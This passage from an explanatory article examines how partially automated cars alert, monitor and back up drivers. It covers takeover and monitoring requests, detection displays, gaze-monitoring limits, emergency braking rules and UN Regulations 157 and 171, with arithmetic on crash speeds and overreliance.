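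Lu cites experiments by Tijerina and colleagues and by Naujoks and colleagues in which drivers responded less to warnings after repeated false alarms. An unnecessary request to look at the road takes a few seconds of the driver's attention, while an unnecessary request to take over interrupts the journey and may cause sudden braking. This is a good reason to use monitoring requests for uncertain cases and save takeover requests for likely ones. Lu's participants tolerated monitoring requests at crossings where nothing happened, but each drive lasted only about 14 minutes, and an owner who hears one at every crossing for a year might stop looking up.

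A car can also show its uncertainty with a symbol or coloured light. Lu describes a simulator study by Beller and colleagues in which drivers who saw an uncertainty symbol in unclear situations intervened with more time to spare when the automation failed. A silent display doesn't interrupt drivers the way a spoken request does, but Lu notes that they may neglect it when busy with something else.

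### Showing the driver what the car has detected

Wang and colleagues tested displays that could help drivers spot a silent failure. They put 48 drivers in a moving simulator and projected information onto the view of the road. One group saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Half of each group drove by day and half by night. Each driver faced six silent failures, three with a visible hazard and three with one hidden at first.

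During a failure, the display showed no box around the hazard, or showed a planned path running into it, and the car gave no warning. The driver therefore still had to interpret evidence, but could do so sooner. In the motorway example, the driver may see no sign of the problem in the car's speed for the first 1.7 seconds, but could notice a missing box as soon as the vehicle comes into view, if the car normally detects vehicles at that distance.

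Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display, on a scale where scores ran from 2.3 to 7. They also rated it 0.45 points higher than drivers who saw both the boxes and the path, possibly because the combined display was cluttered.

The display had no statistically significant main effect on whether drivers took over in time. Lighting and visibility mattered much more. In the fitted model, the odds of taking over in time were about 15 times as high by day as at night, and about nine times as high when the hazard was visible as when it was hidden at first. Drivers also took over 0.59 seconds later at night and 1.06 seconds later when the hazard was hidden at first.

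Wang and colleagues argue that the displays did help indirectly, by raising awareness, which in turn predicted success. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, so those who had just taken over in time may have felt more aware because they had succeeded. The absence of a main effect is not conclusive either, since each combination of display and lighting had only six drivers, too few to rule out a useful benefit.

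The experiment counted drivers as successful if they pressed the brake or turned the wheel far enough before the collision. The simulator then paused and skipped the rest of the event, so the researchers did not test whether drivers could avoid the hazard. On average, drivers took over about 1.1 seconds before the collision. With that much time, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 34 mph or less.

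Drivers had also practised one silent failure beforehand, so they knew what a missing box or a bad path might mean. The results table lists 218 outcomes, although 48 drivers with six failures each would give 288. Of the listed outcomes, 186 (about 85%) were successes. Owners who had not practised would probably do worse.

The displays that included the planned path increased trust. On a scale where scores ran from 0 to 91, trust was about 16 points higher with the path alone and 21 points higher with both path and boxes than with no display. Wang and colleagues treat this as a benefit, but that is questionable when the automation is failing, since every driver who crashed on the Volvo test track had reported high trust.

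A display could also mislead drivers about a design limit. If a cruise control has detected a stopped vehicle but won't brake for it at high speed, a box around that vehicle on the display is accurate but falsely reassuring. The driver needs to know how the car will respond, which the planned path is meant to show.

### What driver monitoring can detect

Driver monitoring helps with the first step, looking at the road, by alerting drivers when they look away for too long. How the system defines "too long" makes a large difference.

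Any 0.2-second look at the road restarted Ford's five-second timer. The 2023 protocol from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, is stricter. It calls for a warning after a single look away of about three seconds, and also when shorter looks away add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds.

In San Antonio, the driver's last looks at the screen were too short to exceed either single-glance limit, but he had looked away for at least 14 of the last 30 seconds, well over Euro NCAP's cumulative limit. A system using that cumulative limit should have classed him as distracted.

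Another warning might not have helped the driver any more than the one he got eight seconds before impact. A stricter criterion is more useful if the car responds to an ignored warning, for example by slowing down or ending hands-free mode. Euro NCAP's criteria affect a car's rating, not whether a manufacturer may sell it, and they have no legal force in the United States.

Stricter limits would probably not have helped in Philadelphia, where the camera seems to have misjudged the driver's gaze, or on the Volvo test track, where drivers crashed while looking straight at the object.

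### Braking without the driver

Automatic emergency braking can remove the whole double task. If it works, the car stops whether or not the driver has seen the hazard, recognised the failure or chosen a response.

A US safety standard, FMVSS 127, will require automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. Cars will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. In the tests above 50 mph, the driver has already begun to brake, but not hard enough, so cars must avoid a collision without the driver's help only at lower speeds. Between 62 and 90 mph, the system must brake when a collision is imminent but need not prevent it.

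Both fatal BlueCruise crashes happened at over 70 mph. Suppose that a system starts braking at the distance from which it can just stop a car travelling at 62 mph. The speed left at impact for a faster car is

impact speed = √(*v*² − 62²)

where *v* is the approach speed in mph. A car travelling at 70 mph would hit the stopped vehicle at about 32 mph, and one at 75 mph would hit it at about 42. Those are serious crashes, but they involve much less energy than the originals. At 75 mph, braking would remove about two-thirds of it.

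The calculation assumes that the system recognises the vehicle as a hazard. This is the hardest part, and Ford's system did not do it in Philadelphia. A system can pass a test with a standard target on a clear track and still miss an unlit car at night. If emergency braking uses the same camera and radar as the cruise control, it may miss the same things. A carmaker could make emergency braking respond to weaker evidence, but it would then brake more often when there is no hazard.

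Emergency braking therefore helps most when a hazard appears late at moderate speed and the driver is looking elsewhere. At motorway speeds the driver still has to see the hazard well before the system would act, because the car needs a much longer distance to stop.

### What UN rules require

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, and UN Regulation 171, adopted in 2024, covers driver assistance at Level 2. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe administers both. The table compares their main requirements as originally adopted.

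| | Regulation 157 (Level 3) | Regulation 171 (Level 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May the driver stop watching the road? | Yes, until the car issues a takeover request | No |
| How does the car check on the driver? | It looks for at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available | It alerts the driver after no more than 5 seconds of looking away |
| How long does the driver have to take over? | Normally at least 10 seconds before the car begins a manoeuvre to reduce the risk | No guaranteed period |
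| What happens if the driver does not respond? | The car slows down and stops | The alerts escalate, and the car eventually stops |

Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis. It is also within the range at which Lu's participants stopped getting better at placing the surrounding cars, which was 7 to 12 seconds. A driver should have time to put something down, look around and choose a response. However, a severe fault can shorten the period, and ten seconds may not be enough for someone who has fallen asleep.

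The automation also has to keep driving during those ten seconds. Amendments that took effect in 2023 raised the maximum speed under Regulation 157 from 60 to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, and the automation must handle any hazard in that distance without the driver's help.

Regulation 171 guarantees no such interval because a Level 2 driver is supposed to be ready to act at once. It limits looking away to five seconds, but in the motorway example the stopped vehicle is 4.8 seconds away when it comes into view, so a driver who looked down at that moment could hit it before the alert was due. The rule can stop drivers from spending long periods on a phone, but it doesn't ensure they are looking when the hazard appears. Neither regulation applies in the United States, where both BlueCruise crashes took place.

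### Could more help increase reliance?

Warnings, displays and automatic braking might lead drivers to watch the road less. If drivers learn that the car always warns them when they need to act, they may assume they don't need to act when there is no warning.

The strongest evidence for this objection comes from the last drive in Lu's experiment. The car prompted drivers to monitor the road as before, but issued no takeover request when the pedestrians stepped out. Drivers responded later than they had with a request, and some did not respond at all. Lu had told them that a takeover request would come if the system detected a critical event, and two earlier drives had confirmed this. Owners of a reliable system would come to expect the same over months.

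The slower responses don't prove that the warnings caused overreliance, because drivers generally respond faster with a takeover request than without one. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need a group who faced the same silent failure but had received no takeover requests beforehand. If they responded sooner than Lu's participants, that would be good evidence that the requests had taught people to wait.

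Other results from the experiment count against the objection. Between crossings, drivers looked at the road 17.7% of the time with monitoring requests and 16.4% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The requests did not make drivers look at the road noticeably less, but these drivers were playing a game and already paid it little attention. The attention of a Level 2 driver who starts out watching the road most of the time could fall further.

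Reliance probably also depends on the type of help. Drivers hear takeover requests often enough to learn to wait for them, but many will rarely or never experience emergency braking, so they have less chance to get used to depending on it. They could still rely on it because of something they read or a salesperson told them.

Some extra reliance can be worth accepting if the help prevents enough crashes. Suppose the automation misses 10,000 hazards and 5% of drivers are inattentive. If attentive drivers avoid every hazard and inattentive drivers avoid none, there are 500 crashes. If emergency braking prevents half of them, 250 remain, and inattention would have to double to 10% to cancel the benefit.

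But the prevented crashes and the added crashes would happen on different journeys. Suppose that emergency braking prevents every crash in half the hazards and has no effect on the other half, and that inattention rises from 5% to 7%. Total crashes would fall from 500 to 350, but crashes that the system can't prevent would rise from 250 to 350. Those would include collisions at over 70 mph with stopped vehicles, which an attentive driver could have avoided.
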